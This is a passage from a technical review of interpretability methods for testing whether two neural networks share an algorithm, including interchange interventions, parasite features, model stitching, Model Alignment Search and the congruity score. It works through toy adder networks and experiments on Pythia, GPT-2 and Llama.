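The proof depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can look up the value of any variable the algorithm might use. A swap then combines a value from the source with the rest of the base. The map can assign this combination to a pattern of activations that makes the network give the predicted output, and the third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists.

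P's algorithm can't fit Q's middle layer in this way, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same a and t there. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the four-object equality task with an invertible neural network as the map. IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, whereas with a linear map it dropped sharply in the last layer. IIA exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

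They then studied Pythia models on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The candidate algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. It almost perfectly fitted both models with random weights and small trained models that can't do the task.

By this standard, two untrained networks would count as running the same algorithm even though neither can do the task, because the map itself performs the computation. A test with an unrestricted map therefore can't establish whether two networks share a mechanism.

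### Objection: a linear map can link unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions does not solve the problem. We can make Q pass the test for P's algorithm by adding a neuron that copies c into Q's middle layer and has no outgoing weights. Q still computes t = b + c and returns a + t.

The layer now holds a, t and c, so a linear map can compute a + b as s = a + t − c. We can describe the layer by s, a and c, replace the base's s with the source's, and convert back to the original neurons using t = s + c − a. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), s becomes 9 and t becomes 9 + 3 − 1 = 11. Q then returns 1 + 11 = 12, as P's algorithm predicts. The outputs match this way for every base and source, so IIA is 100%, even though Q still adds b and c first.

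A rotation can also succeed if the idle neuron's activation is large enough. If that neuron holds 10c, swapping along a single direction changes the output by 99.5% of the required amount. In the example, Q returns 11.97, which rounds to 12.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this problem. A parasite feature combines two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation. Activations along the discriminative direction separate inputs by some property, and moving the activations along the steering direction changes the output. The alignment map reads the property from the discriminative direction and uses it to move the activations along the steering direction, which creates a causal link that the network itself does not use.

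For a yes-or-no property, Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make this link if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also produced parasite features in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia 1B, they looked for a variable that makes a verb plural if the subject is a woman and singular if the subject is a man. English has no such rule, so there is no reason to expect the model to follow one. Yet swapping the supposed variable strongly affected the verb, even in new sentences.

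Another experiment tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might record whether the last digits add up to more than 9 and require a carry. Replacing this variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not isolate this variable, but the slightly more flexible map could, and it also worked on new sums.

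Two further checks suggested that the model doesn't use this variable:

- Deleting the two coordinates barely affected addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random coordinates.
- Moving the activations around in the plane of these coordinates showed that one direction separated sums with and without a carry, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. For a genuine feature, the agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the two directions lined up.

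Sutter and colleagues could also connect the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which a real carry would not produce. They caution that other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion, and that Llama may still represent the carry nonlinearly somewhere else. Their results are therefore evidence against this particular alignment, but not against the broader claim that Llama carries the 1.

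### Reply: restrict the map and test it on new cases

One reply to all three objections is to use the simplest alignment map that could plausibly work. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested in 2025, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while a sufficiently complex nonlinear map scored nearly 100% from the start. A linear map is therefore more informative about what training changed.

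But restricting the map helps only if the restriction's assumption about how the network encodes variables is correct. A rotation, for example, may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. A simple map also does not rule out competing explanations, since the perfect mappings that Méloux and colleagues found assign each variable to ordinary neurons, without any rotation.

Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights, as Geiger and colleagues did for the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A high score on a trained network is weak evidence that it carries out the algorithm if an untrained network of the same size scores almost as high.

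Testing on new cases is more useful the more they differ from the training data. In the names task, the nonlinear map worked on new sentences but failed on names that were not in its training data. It had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable.

The new cases must also include some where the competing explanations predict different outputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) trained image networks on digits whose shape and ink colour always indicated the same answer. The networks made no errors on new images of this kind. But under interventions that changed only one variable, their outputs differed from the shape-based explanation's predictions half the time, because they had learned to rely on colour.

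Parasite features pass ordinary tests on new cases because the false link works as well on new inputs as on old ones. Detecting them requires other checks, such as deleting the supposed variable. Deleting s from P makes its sums wrong, while deleting the idle neuron from Q leaves its sums correct, though Q then no longer fits P's algorithm.

### Reply: let different algorithms explain different inputs

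A middling IIA is hard to interpret, because the algorithm could be slightly wrong for every input or exactly right for only some of them. Pîslar and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-2 small. The model kept the three numbers a, b and c separate up to layer 4 and had fully added them by layer 11. In between, none of the three possible orders of addition fitted perfectly. "a + b first" fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't use c when it processes b.

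They solve this by assigning different inputs to different algorithms. They tested every pair of inputs in both directions, then collected as many inputs as possible for each algorithm while keeping IIA above a chosen threshold. They assigned any remaining inputs to the trivial model. They call the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation the strength of the hypothesis. In a logic task with 64 inputs, single algorithms explained at most half of the inputs with perfect IIA, while one combination of algorithms explained 75% and another 88%.

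Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a similar division to find what is missing from an algorithm. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each statement is true half the time. At one point in the network, the final answer seemed to be present, with an IIA of about 0.78. The algorithm worked well on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" is false, and on those inputs the final answer equals o₃. So the network was apparently storing o₃ at that point instead of the final answer.

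Swapping o₃ alone could give a score close to the one Li and colleagues observed, even though o₃ is the wrong variable. If "o₁ and o₂" is false in the base, which happens three-quarters of the time, the swap gives the output predicted for the final answer with probability 0.875. Otherwise, the probability is 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81.

They then added "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable and repeated the process until they had recovered the whole algorithm. They also trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which guards against groups that exist only by chance in the sample.

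Two networks can therefore have the same IIA for an algorithm while following it on different inputs. To conclude that they share a combined algorithm, researchers need to check that both networks use each part of it on the same inputs.

### What it means when one algorithm fits both networks

Suppose two networks trained from different seeds both fit the hypothesis that a and b are added first. In each network, a rotation isolates a few coordinates, and swapping their values between inputs changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, even on new numbers for which other orders of addition predict different outputs. The same search fails on random networks, the coordinates can't be split into a and b, and deleting them ruins the sums. These results would be strong evidence that both networks compute a + b and use it to reach the answer.

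The two networks could still differ below the stated level of detail, for example in how they compute a + b. A high IIA without the other checks supports the weaker conclusion that researchers can control both networks *as if* they computed a + b.

If we find the algorithm in only one of the networks, the other may still run it. The search may have covered the wrong layer, or the network may encode a + b in a way that a rotation can't isolate. We could rule out every possible map for Q's original middle layer because it discards information that P's algorithm needs. A large trained network may discard very little, so a failed search there is much weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ.

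## Can one network use the other's activations?

Researchers can also compare two networks without first proposing an algorithm. They feed activations from one network into the other and check whether the second network still gives the right answers. This test has several versions, and the simplest is very easy to pass.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network, the front network, to the late layers of another, the receiver:

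1. The researcher picks a layer in each network and freezes the weights of both networks.
2. The researcher inserts a small connector T, which turns the front network's activations into activations for the receiver. For an input x, the stitched network computes g_late(T(f_early(x))), where f is the front network and g is the receiver.
3. Training adjusts only the connector.
4. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's own accuracy.

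T is usually a linear map plus a constant. It can change coordinates, but it is too simple to do much computation of its own.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare two targets for training the connector. Task loss matching adjusts T to make the stitched network's answers as accurate as possible. Direct matching ignores the answers and minimises

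‖T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)‖,

which is the distance between the connector's output and the activations that the receiver itself produces for the same input.

Stitching P to Q can score 100% even though the two networks run different algorithms. P's middle layer holds c and s = a + b. Q's middle layer holds a and t = b + c, and its last layer adds the two. A connector trained on the task can put s where Q normally has a, and c where Q normally has t. On (1, 2, 3), Q then adds 3 and 3 and returns 6. The stitched network is right for every input.

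Direct matching has to recover a and t from s and c, which is impossible because many pairs of a and b give the same s. If the three numbers vary independently and equally, the best guess for both a and b is half of s. Q then receives 1.5 and 4.5 instead of 1 and 5, but the two errors cancel and Q still returns 6. Overall, the connector reproduces only two-thirds of the variance in Q's activations. So direct matching reveals the difference between P and Q only if we score the distance between activations, not the accuracy of the answers.

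### Stitching layers that do different jobs

Early stitching studies found that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be combined with little loss of accuracy. Many researchers took this as evidence that successful networks learn similar representations. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) then tested layers at different depths by training 16 small image-recognition networks and stitching every layer of each one to every layer of the others.

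A front layer worked with almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although Hernandez and colleagues had expected it to work with only one or two layers at a similar depth. Most stitches involving untrained networks failed, so the connectors weren't solving the task on their own. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers may keep all the information the receiver needs, or that the connector may produce unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answer. They could not tell from their measurements which explanation was correct.

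Balogh and Jelasity found evidence that connectors can produce unrealistic activations. For each layer, they trained a detector to recognise activations that the layer doesn't produce on ordinary images. When they trained connectors on the task, the detector could usually separate the connector's output completely from the layer's normal activations, even though most of the stitched networks were accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started with a connector that changed nothing. The stitch from P to Q has the same problem. If a, b and c range from 1 to 10, Q's first neuron never exceeds 10 in normal use, but on the input (9, 8, 1) the connector sets it to 17.

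They also repeated the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had used for CKA, this time on ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten vision transformers. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds. They added a version that compared the layers of a single network, where every layer should be most similar to itself.

| Score | ResNet, same network | ResNet, different seeds | Transformer, same network | Transformer, different seeds |
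|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, by accuracy | 63.8% | 35.3% | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 66.4% | 100% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

With task loss matching, a layer often seemed more similar to some other layer than to itself. Direct matching corrects this, and it produces normal activations whenever the similarity score is high. But no score reliably matched layers between transformers.

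### Stitching networks that use different information

Stitching can also succeed when the two networks have learned to recognise different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise digits on coloured backgrounds and ignore the colour, and another to recognise the colour and ignore the digit. They then trained connectors on pictures where each digit had its own background colour. When the colour network supplied the early layers, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone, at every layer they tried.

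The colour network might have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, the researchers used plain coloured images without digits. They also replaced the front network with random noise, with one cluster per class, and tried networks trained on other kinds of data. In the table, a stitch counts as successful if its accuracy is at least as high as the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

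| In front | Receiver | Where stitching succeeded | Best stitched accuracy | Receiver's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on plain colours | Greyscale digits | All 5 positions | 100% | 99.0% |
| Network trained on photographs (10 classes) | Birdsong | Last of 6 positions | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered random noise | Photographs (ImageNet) | Last 4 of 6 positions | 100% | 76.1% |
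| Network trained on restyled photographs | Photographs (ImageNet) | Nowhere | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is weaker than it seems, because at the last position the receiver contributes only its final classification layer. The noise result is a more serious problem, because the noise passed through several of the receiver's blocks.

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the activations form well-separated clusters. The connector only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the required label, whatever the cluster originally stood for. They stitched a digit-reading network to itself so that it labelled every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. Accuracy fell when they added noise that blurred the clusters together.

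One possible remedy is to require stitching to succeed in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega prove that a single stitch can only show that the front network's activations contain the information the receiver needs for the task. The receiver's activations may contain more or less information than the front network needs. They therefore stitch each pair of networks in both directions and take the lower score. In their experiments, the two directions often gave very different results.

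However, this doesn't solve the problem of different information. When Smith and colleagues put the digit network in front of the colour network, stitching also succeeded at some layers. Each network separates the ten classes, so each can supply the clusters the other needs.

### Testing what the networks ignore

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) argues that ordinary stitching fails here because it doesn't test which differences between inputs each network ignores. In the earlier example, where cows always stand on grass, a connector can easily link a front network that recognises the grass to a receiver that recognises the cow's shape.

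Invariance-aware stitching trains the connector on artificial images instead. The researcher starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the front network's activations at the chosen layer nearly match those for a real photograph. For the cow photograph, the result might contain grassy texture but no cow. The training target is the receiver's own response to this artificial image.

The receiver does not classify the artificial image as a cow, so the connector learns to map the front network's "grass" activations to a response other than "cow". The real photograph produces almost the same activations in the front network, so the stitched network now misclassifies it. If both networks were insensitive to the same differences, the receiver would have responded to the artificial image as it does to the photograph, and the stitch would have worked. The connector has to be trained on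 the receiver's responses, because if it were trained on the correct labels, it would learn to produce "cow" for the artificial image.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four front networks into one receiver trained on CIFAR-10:

- the receiver itself
- a network trained from a different seed
- a network that first learned from unlabelled images
- a network that relied on added pixels whose colour gave away the class.

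With ordinary stitching, all four networks seemed very similar to the receiver in the deep layers, whether the connector was trained to match the labels, the receiver's outputs or its activations. Direct matching therefore doesn't solve the problem of different information either. With invariance-aware stitching, similarity fell more steeply for each successive network on the list, and for the last one it quickly reached chance.

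Another experiment added class-revealing pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary connectors learned to exploit these pixels, while invariance-aware connectors mostly didn't. The two methods also gave different results for robust networks, which are trained to resist adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to cause errors). Ordinary stitching had suggested that robust networks are similar to normally trained ones. Invariance-aware stitching found clear differences between the two kinds, and found that pairs of robust networks are more similar than any other pairing.

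All of these experiments used image classifiers, and nobody has an independent measure of how similar the networks are. In transformers, training the connector to match the receiver's outputs gave higher similarity than training it to match the receiver's activations, but it also let the connector exploit more of the unfamiliar pixels.

Invariance-aware stitching can't distinguish P from Q if the target is the receiver's output. P's middle layer is the same for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), and Q returns 6 for both. The method detects when two networks rely on different information, but P and Q rely on the same information and combine it in a different order.

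### Swapping part of the activations in both directions

Stitching replaces all of the receiver's activations at a layer. Interchange interventions replace only part of them, but within a single network. In *Model Alignment Search*, Satchel Grant combines the two in a method called MAS. To transfer information from network A to network B, MAS runs A on a source input and B on a base input, then computes

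h_new = R_B⁻¹[(1 − D)·R_B·h_base + D·R_A·h_source].

- h_source is A's activations on the source, and h_base is B's activations on the base.
- R_A and R_B are learned rotations, one per network, each with a scale factor. They turn both networks' activations into shared coordinates.
- D·R_A·h_source keeps the first k coordinates of A's activations, which hold the information to transfer.
- (1 − D)·R_B·h_base keeps all of B's other coordinates.
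- R_B⁻¹ turns the combination back into activations for B's neurons, and B then runs as usual.

If A and B are the same network, this is the DAS formula.

Activations can be transferred in four directions when comparing networks A and B: A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B. Model Alignment Search (MAS) trains its rotations on all four and reports the lowest interchange intervention accuracy among them. The swaps within each network help keep irrelevant information out of the shared coordinates. Each network uses the same rotation for sending and receiving, so MAS can't succeed by finding two unrelated translations, as two separate connectors could. Comparing ten networks takes ten rotations, while stitching every pair in both directions takes 90 connectors.

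MAS can transfer a particular variable, such as a running count. It can also transfer everything relevant to the output, in which case the receiving network should continue as the source network would have.

Grant also simulated the case where researchers can record from one network but can't intervene on it, as often happens with brains. When training included no swaps into that network, transfers into it were much less accurate than with full MAS, so success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other. Adding a training target that pulled the swapped activations towards suitable recorded ones improved accuracy.

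### Exchanging a count

Grant tested MAS on small networks trained on the counting task described earlier, with up to 20 symbols. Recurrent networks trained from different seeds could exchange their internal states successfully. Recurrent networks could not do this with transformers, even though their hidden activations scored as quite similar on CKA and RSA.

This is because the recurrent networks keep a running count, while the transformer recomputes the count at each step, so replacing the transformer's activations at one step has little lasting effect. CKA and RSA can't detect this.

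*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves that linear stitching can't lose much accuracy if the two representations are well aligned on a measure closely related to CKA and small changes in the receiver's activations cause only small changes in its output. This may seem to conflict with the transformer case, but the proof assumes that the receiver's output depends only on the activations it gets through the connector, while the transformer's output can also depend on every other position in the sequence.

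Larger models show a similar gap. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all three pairs of text-generating models it tested had detectable alignment, but that transferring activations during generation had the intended effect in only one.

The counting experiments also show why MAS is stricter than stitching. For pairs of recurrent networks, MAS could transfer the whole behaviour with as few as 4 of the 128 dimensions, while stitching worked almost perfectly with a connector of rank 2, which passes on only two independent numbers. Grant gives two reasons why stitching needs fewer dimensions. First, a connector can use parts of the front network's activations that have no effect on that network's own output. Second, the connector replaces all of the receiver's activations, so it needs only one working pattern for each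 possible output. In MAS, the transferred coordinates also have to work alongside whatever remains from the base input.

Another experiment trained recurrent networks on different tasks. Some had to give as many responses as there were symbols, others that number modulo 4, and others that number rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS could isolate a count within each kind of network, but exchanging counts between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. So these networks all represent a count, but they seem to encode it differently.

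Networks trained on arithmetic fitted this pattern. Grant could exchange their count of remaining operations with the count in the original networks. Exchanging the running total worked less well, even when the total and the count covered the same range of numbers. The networks may therefore represent a number differently depending on whether they use it for counting or for calculating.

### Toxic and non-toxic language models

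Grant also compared versions of a small DeepSeek language model that were further trained on either toxic or non-toxic text. Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic model, but it did not work significantly better between two non-toxic models than between mixed pairs.

Grant suggests that researchers could use comparisons like this to diagnose a new model by testing it against models known to be toxic or harmless. The result is only a first step towards that. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, so they weren't fully independent. The score measured whether the receiving model predicted the words the source model had written, so it may partly reflect similar writing styles.

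The experiments also used too few networks to estimate how much exchangeability varies from seed to seed. Each counting task had two seeds, with two more for comparisons within a task, and each type of language model had three.

### What does a successful exchange prove?

P and Q can pass even a two-way test if the test swaps everything relevant to the answer. In each network's middle layer, the two neurons sum to the answer, so a 45-degree rotation puts it in a single coordinate. Suppose P's input is (4, 5, 7), so its neurons hold 9 and 7, and Q's input is (1, 2, 3), so its neurons hold 1 and 5. If we replace Q's coordinate for the sum with P's, Q's neurons change to 6 and 10, and Q returns 16, the correct answer for P's input. This works in all four directions and for all inputs, although P and Q add the numbers in different orders.

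The test can distinguish P from Q if we try to exchange a + b specifically, because no swap in Q's middle layer has the effect of changing a + b. But to choose that variable, we again need a hypothesis about the algorithm.

Even then, the result can mislead. The idle neuron holding 10c that allowed a rotation to make Q look as if it used a + b also lets P and Q exchange a + b almost perfectly in both directions. Grant acknowledges that MAS can't guarantee that the shared coordinates contain no irrelevant activity, and tries to limit such activity by using few coordinates.

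Another problem is that a swap may create activations that the receiving network never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is common even when the swap is within one network. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

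Swapped activations can differ from those the network normally produces. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which may produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem with an extra training target that keeps swapped activations close to normal ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this made the swapped activations more realistic without lowering accuracy.

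A successful two-way exchange is therefore good evidence that both networks can use the same information in the same form, at the layers tested. It doesn't show how either network computed that information. The evidence for a shared mechanism is much stronger if the networks can exchange several intermediate variables, one at a time, and the swapped activations stay within their normal range.

### What does a failed exchange prove?

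A failed exchange may only mean that the networks encode the same variable differently. Suppose two networks both run P, but one stores s and the other stores s² and takes the square root later. If we copy s = 9 from the first network into the second, the second takes the square root and gets 3. On (1, 2, 3) it then returns 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 9 + 3 = 12. A scale factor can fix this for one value of s but not for all of them, so MAS fails even though both networks add a and b first.

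The search may also have missed a mapping that exists. Balogh and Jelasity take failed task loss matching as evidence that two representations are functionally different, since that test is so easy to pass. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because a failed stitch doesn't show whether no good linear connector exists or training just didn't find one. A stitch can also fail because the front network performs poorly, which they think may explain the result for restyled photographs.

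Swapping a variable between inputs within each network helps separate these possibilities. If both networks respond correctly to these swaps but not to swaps between networks, they probably both use the variable but encode it differently. The networks trained on different counting tasks fit this pattern. If the swap fails within one network, that network may not keep the variable at that point, as with the transformer's count, though failing to find the variable doesn't by itself prove that it's absent.

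## Can sameness be judged without knowing the algorithm?

To exchange a particular variable between two networks, researchers have to guess which variables the networks use. Nobody has a good list of candidate algorithms for most of what language models do. Sun and Toneva therefore ask only whether two networks run the same algorithm, whatever it is. The answer can be useful even if the algorithm stays unknown. If a small model and a large one work the same way on a task, researchers can study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

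### Comparing sets of networks

Sun and Toneva call two interpretations (algorithms at a chosen level of detail) equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The definition compares whole sets of networks because a single network can fit several algorithms. For example, Q with an extra idle neuron that holds c fits both P's and Q's algorithms if we allow linear alignment maps. But the original Q fits only its own algorithm, so the two algorithms are not equivalent.

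We also have to fix the level of detail in advance, because the trivial model fits every network that solves the task. Sun and Toneva prove that if we count two networks as equivalent whenever they match at *some* level, equivalence is just equal behaviour.

Real networks rarely match exactly, so Sun and Toneva define a distance between interpretations. They start with a distance d between implementations, based on the networks' internal activations. For each implementation of one interpretation, they find the nearest implementation of the other, and they take the largest of these gaps in either direction:

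d_interp(A₁, A₂) = max{ max_F min_G d(F, G), max_G min_F d(F, G) },

where F runs over the implementations of A₁ and G over those of A₂. Suppose that A₁'s implementations lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and A₂'s at 1 and 4. The sets share the network at 1, but the network at 4 is 3 away from the nearest implementation of A₁, so the distance is 3.

### The congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm. Sun and Toneva instead generate a sample by editing the two networks. If the networks share an interpretation, Sun and Toneva reason, suitable edits to one should make it look like the other. Their score, congruity, works as follows:

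1. Set a counter s to 0.
2. Make two variants of network 1, h₁ and h₁*, by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
3. Make two variants of network 2, h₂ and h₂*, in the same way.
4. Record the variants' activations.
5. If h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as it is to h₂, add 1 to s.
6. If h₂ is at least as close to h₂* as it is to h₁, add 1 to s.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been n rounds, then return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

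The distance in steps 5 and 6 is the error that remains after the best linear translation, in whichever direction is worse:

d_repr(R₁, R₂) = max{ min_A ‖AH₁ − H₂‖, min_B ‖H₁ − BH₂‖ }.

H₁ and H₂ contain the activations from all the layers under comparison, and A and B can be any linear maps that don't lengthen any vector.

The table shows four possible results after ten rounds.

| Network 1 closer to its own variant | Network 2 closer to its own variant | s/n | Congruity |
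|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 times | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times | 7 times | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2 | 0 |
| 10 times | 0 times | 1 | 1 |

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison comes out at random, so a network is closer to its own variant about half the time and congruity is about 1. If the sets are completely separate, a network is always closer to its own variant, and congruity is 0.

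The last row shows a flaw in the score. Suppose all of network 1's variants sit at one point, and network 2's variants each sit at distance 1 from it, in directions at right angles to one another (which is possible in a space with many dimensions). Each of network 2's variants is then 1 away from network 1's variants but about 1.41 away from its siblings. Network 1's variants are therefore always closer to their siblings than to the other network's variants, while network 2's never are. Congruity is 1 although the two sets don't overlap. Reporting the two frequencies separately would reveal the problem.

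### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on a task where they knew the algorithms. A network receives ten numbers and has to decide whether they are 1 to 10 in some order. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task. Four are based on sorting, and the other two, which they call counting-based, look for duplicates. Here is how three of them handle lists of three numbers.

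| Algorithm | On (3, 1, 2) | On (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then check that neighbours differ by equal amounts | Differences 1, 1: yes | Differences 1, 0: no |
| Sort, then check that odd and even numbers alternate | Odd, even, odd: yes | Odd, even, even: no |
| For each number, count the smaller ones, then look for repeats | 2, 0, 1: yes | 0, 1, 1: no |

The researchers hand-coded six algorithms as transformers, then trained 100 variants of each to respond to interventions in the same way as the hand-coded version. Each variant started from random weights and had between 2 and 6 layers. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

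Sun and Toneva found high congruity when they compared an algorithm with itself. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The intermediate score makes sense because the sorting algorithms share their first step, then do different things with the sorted list.

The high scores for self-comparisons are weak evidence for the method. If all the variants in a comparison come from the same pool, symmetry makes either outcome equally likely, no matter what the distance measures. The low scores between different algorithms are more informative. The 0.43 is an average over a four-by-four block of scores. If that average includes the four self-comparisons, which should be close to 1, different sorting algorithms score only about 0.24 on average.

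### GPT-2 and Pythia

The second experiment used pretrained language models on a task that requires working out who receives something. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by taking attention heads outside the circuit for this task and replacing their outputs with those from a sentence in which the names were swapped. They then compared the models' activations on 200 sentences.

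Of the two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, average congruity was 0.73 within one and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Among the mixed pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small scored highest. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suspect similarities in the heads that copy the answer.

They count the overall pattern as a success because earlier studies had found different circuits in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. But the difference is subtle. One of those studies, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), describes a three-step Pythia circuit much like the one already known from GPT-2 small. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to turn attention away from it, and a last group promotes the remaining name.

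Copy-suppression heads make words that have already appeared less likely. They help in Pythia, where they suppress the wrong name, but hurt in the original GPT-2 circuit, where they suppress the right one. Tigges and colleagues also found that the circuit in Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate-token heads that larger Pythia models use to detect the repeated name.

At a coarse level, all of these models run the same algorithm. At a finer level, GPT-2 differs from Pythia, and at a still finer level, Pythia-160M may differ from the larger Pythia models. Congruity matches the middle description, but nobody chose that level in advance.

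There is also a simpler explanation for the result. The Pythia models share an architecture, a training dataset and a training setup, so their activations may be similar for reasons unrelated to this task. A score that only detected a model's family would produce much the same pattern. The two unusual mixed pairs suggest that family isn't the only influence. A better control would be a task that GPT-2 and Pythia solve in the same way, or one that two Pythia models solve differently, but Sun and Toneva ran neither of these.

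### Predicting words and naming parts of speech

In the third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, ordinary next-word prediction and naming a word's part of speech after a few examples, such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb". They expected the two processes to be most alike when the next token depends mainly on grammar.

In the control comparison, between part-of-speech naming and the prediction of all kinds of token, congruity was already 0.48. It was no higher for articles and prepositions. It was significantly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and punctuation at the end of a sentence, with a medium-sized effect. The effect was small for other punctuation and opening brackets.

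The ranking fits the hypothesis, although Sun and Toneva chose the groups of tokens by intuition. The control also shows that a middling score needs a baseline before it can be read as partial agreement between algorithms. The score between predicting arbitrary words and part-of-speech naming was higher than the average score between pairs of sorting algorithms.

### Interpretive compression

Sun and Toneva also try to prove that similar activations go with equivalent interpretations. Their bounds depend on how many different networks an interpretation covers. They define interpretive compression as the largest distance between any two of its implementations:

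κ(A) = max d(F, F′), over all implementations F and F′ of A.

If the interpretation is a complete list of one network's neurons and weights, and we allow only one alignment map, that network is its only implementation and κ is 0. The trivial model of addition has the largest possible κ.

The upper bound on the distance between two interpretations is

d_interp(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ(A₁) + κ(A₂) + d_repr(R₁, R₂) + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

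In words, two interpretations must be close if each covers only a narrow range of networks and the two networks have similar activations. The remaining terms are errors:

- Δ limits how much the two networks' outputs differ.
- δ₁ and δ₂ limit the error when a linear map predicts each network's output from a layer's activations, or the activations from the output.
- ω limits the error in using the activations to stand in for the parts of the circuit that d measures.

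Suppose d_repr is 0.1 and each error term is 0.01. If both compressions are 0.05, the bound is 0.25. If both are 5, the bound is 10.15, and even identical activations would lower it only to 10.05. A coarse description fits such different networks that a close match between one pair is weak evidence about the others.

The lower bound is

d_interp(A₁, A₂) ≥ (d_repr(R₁, R₂) − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1),

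where L limits how much a change in a circuit can change its activations. This appears to guarantee that networks with very different activations have different interpretations. However, a lemma in the same paper implies that the numerator is never positive. We can translate network 1's activations into its output with error δ₁, move to network 2's output with error Δ, and translate that into network 2's activations with error δ₂. So d_repr can't exceed δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, and the lower bound never rises above zero.

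The error terms can also be large for the networks that matter here, because a layer that holds intermediate results often can't be reconstructed from the output. For example, P's middle layer holds s and c, and its output is their sum. If a, b and c vary independently and equally, the best linear prediction of s and c from the output leaves 44% of their variance unexplained.

A third bound concerns the probability p that a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. It puts p near 1 if two conditions usually hold for some positive number ε:

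- Two implementations of A₁ are at most κ(A₁) + ε apart.
- An implementation of A₁ and one of A₂ are at least d_interp(A₁, A₂) − ε apart.

The bound as printed can't be right, because it allows any positive ε. A large enough ε automatically satisfies both conditions and would make p equal to 1 even when both networks come from the same set, where p is one half. The argument works only if κ(A₁) + ε is less than d_interp(A₁, A₂) − ε, so the two interpretations must be further apart than A₁'s own implementations are from one another, which is unlikely for a coarse description.

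### The score depends on the edits

Small edits can make two networks look different even if they run the same algorithm. Suppose two seeds both run P, and their activations are 1 apart. If the edits move each network's activations by only about 0.1, each seed is always closer to its own variant than to the other seed, and congruity is 0.

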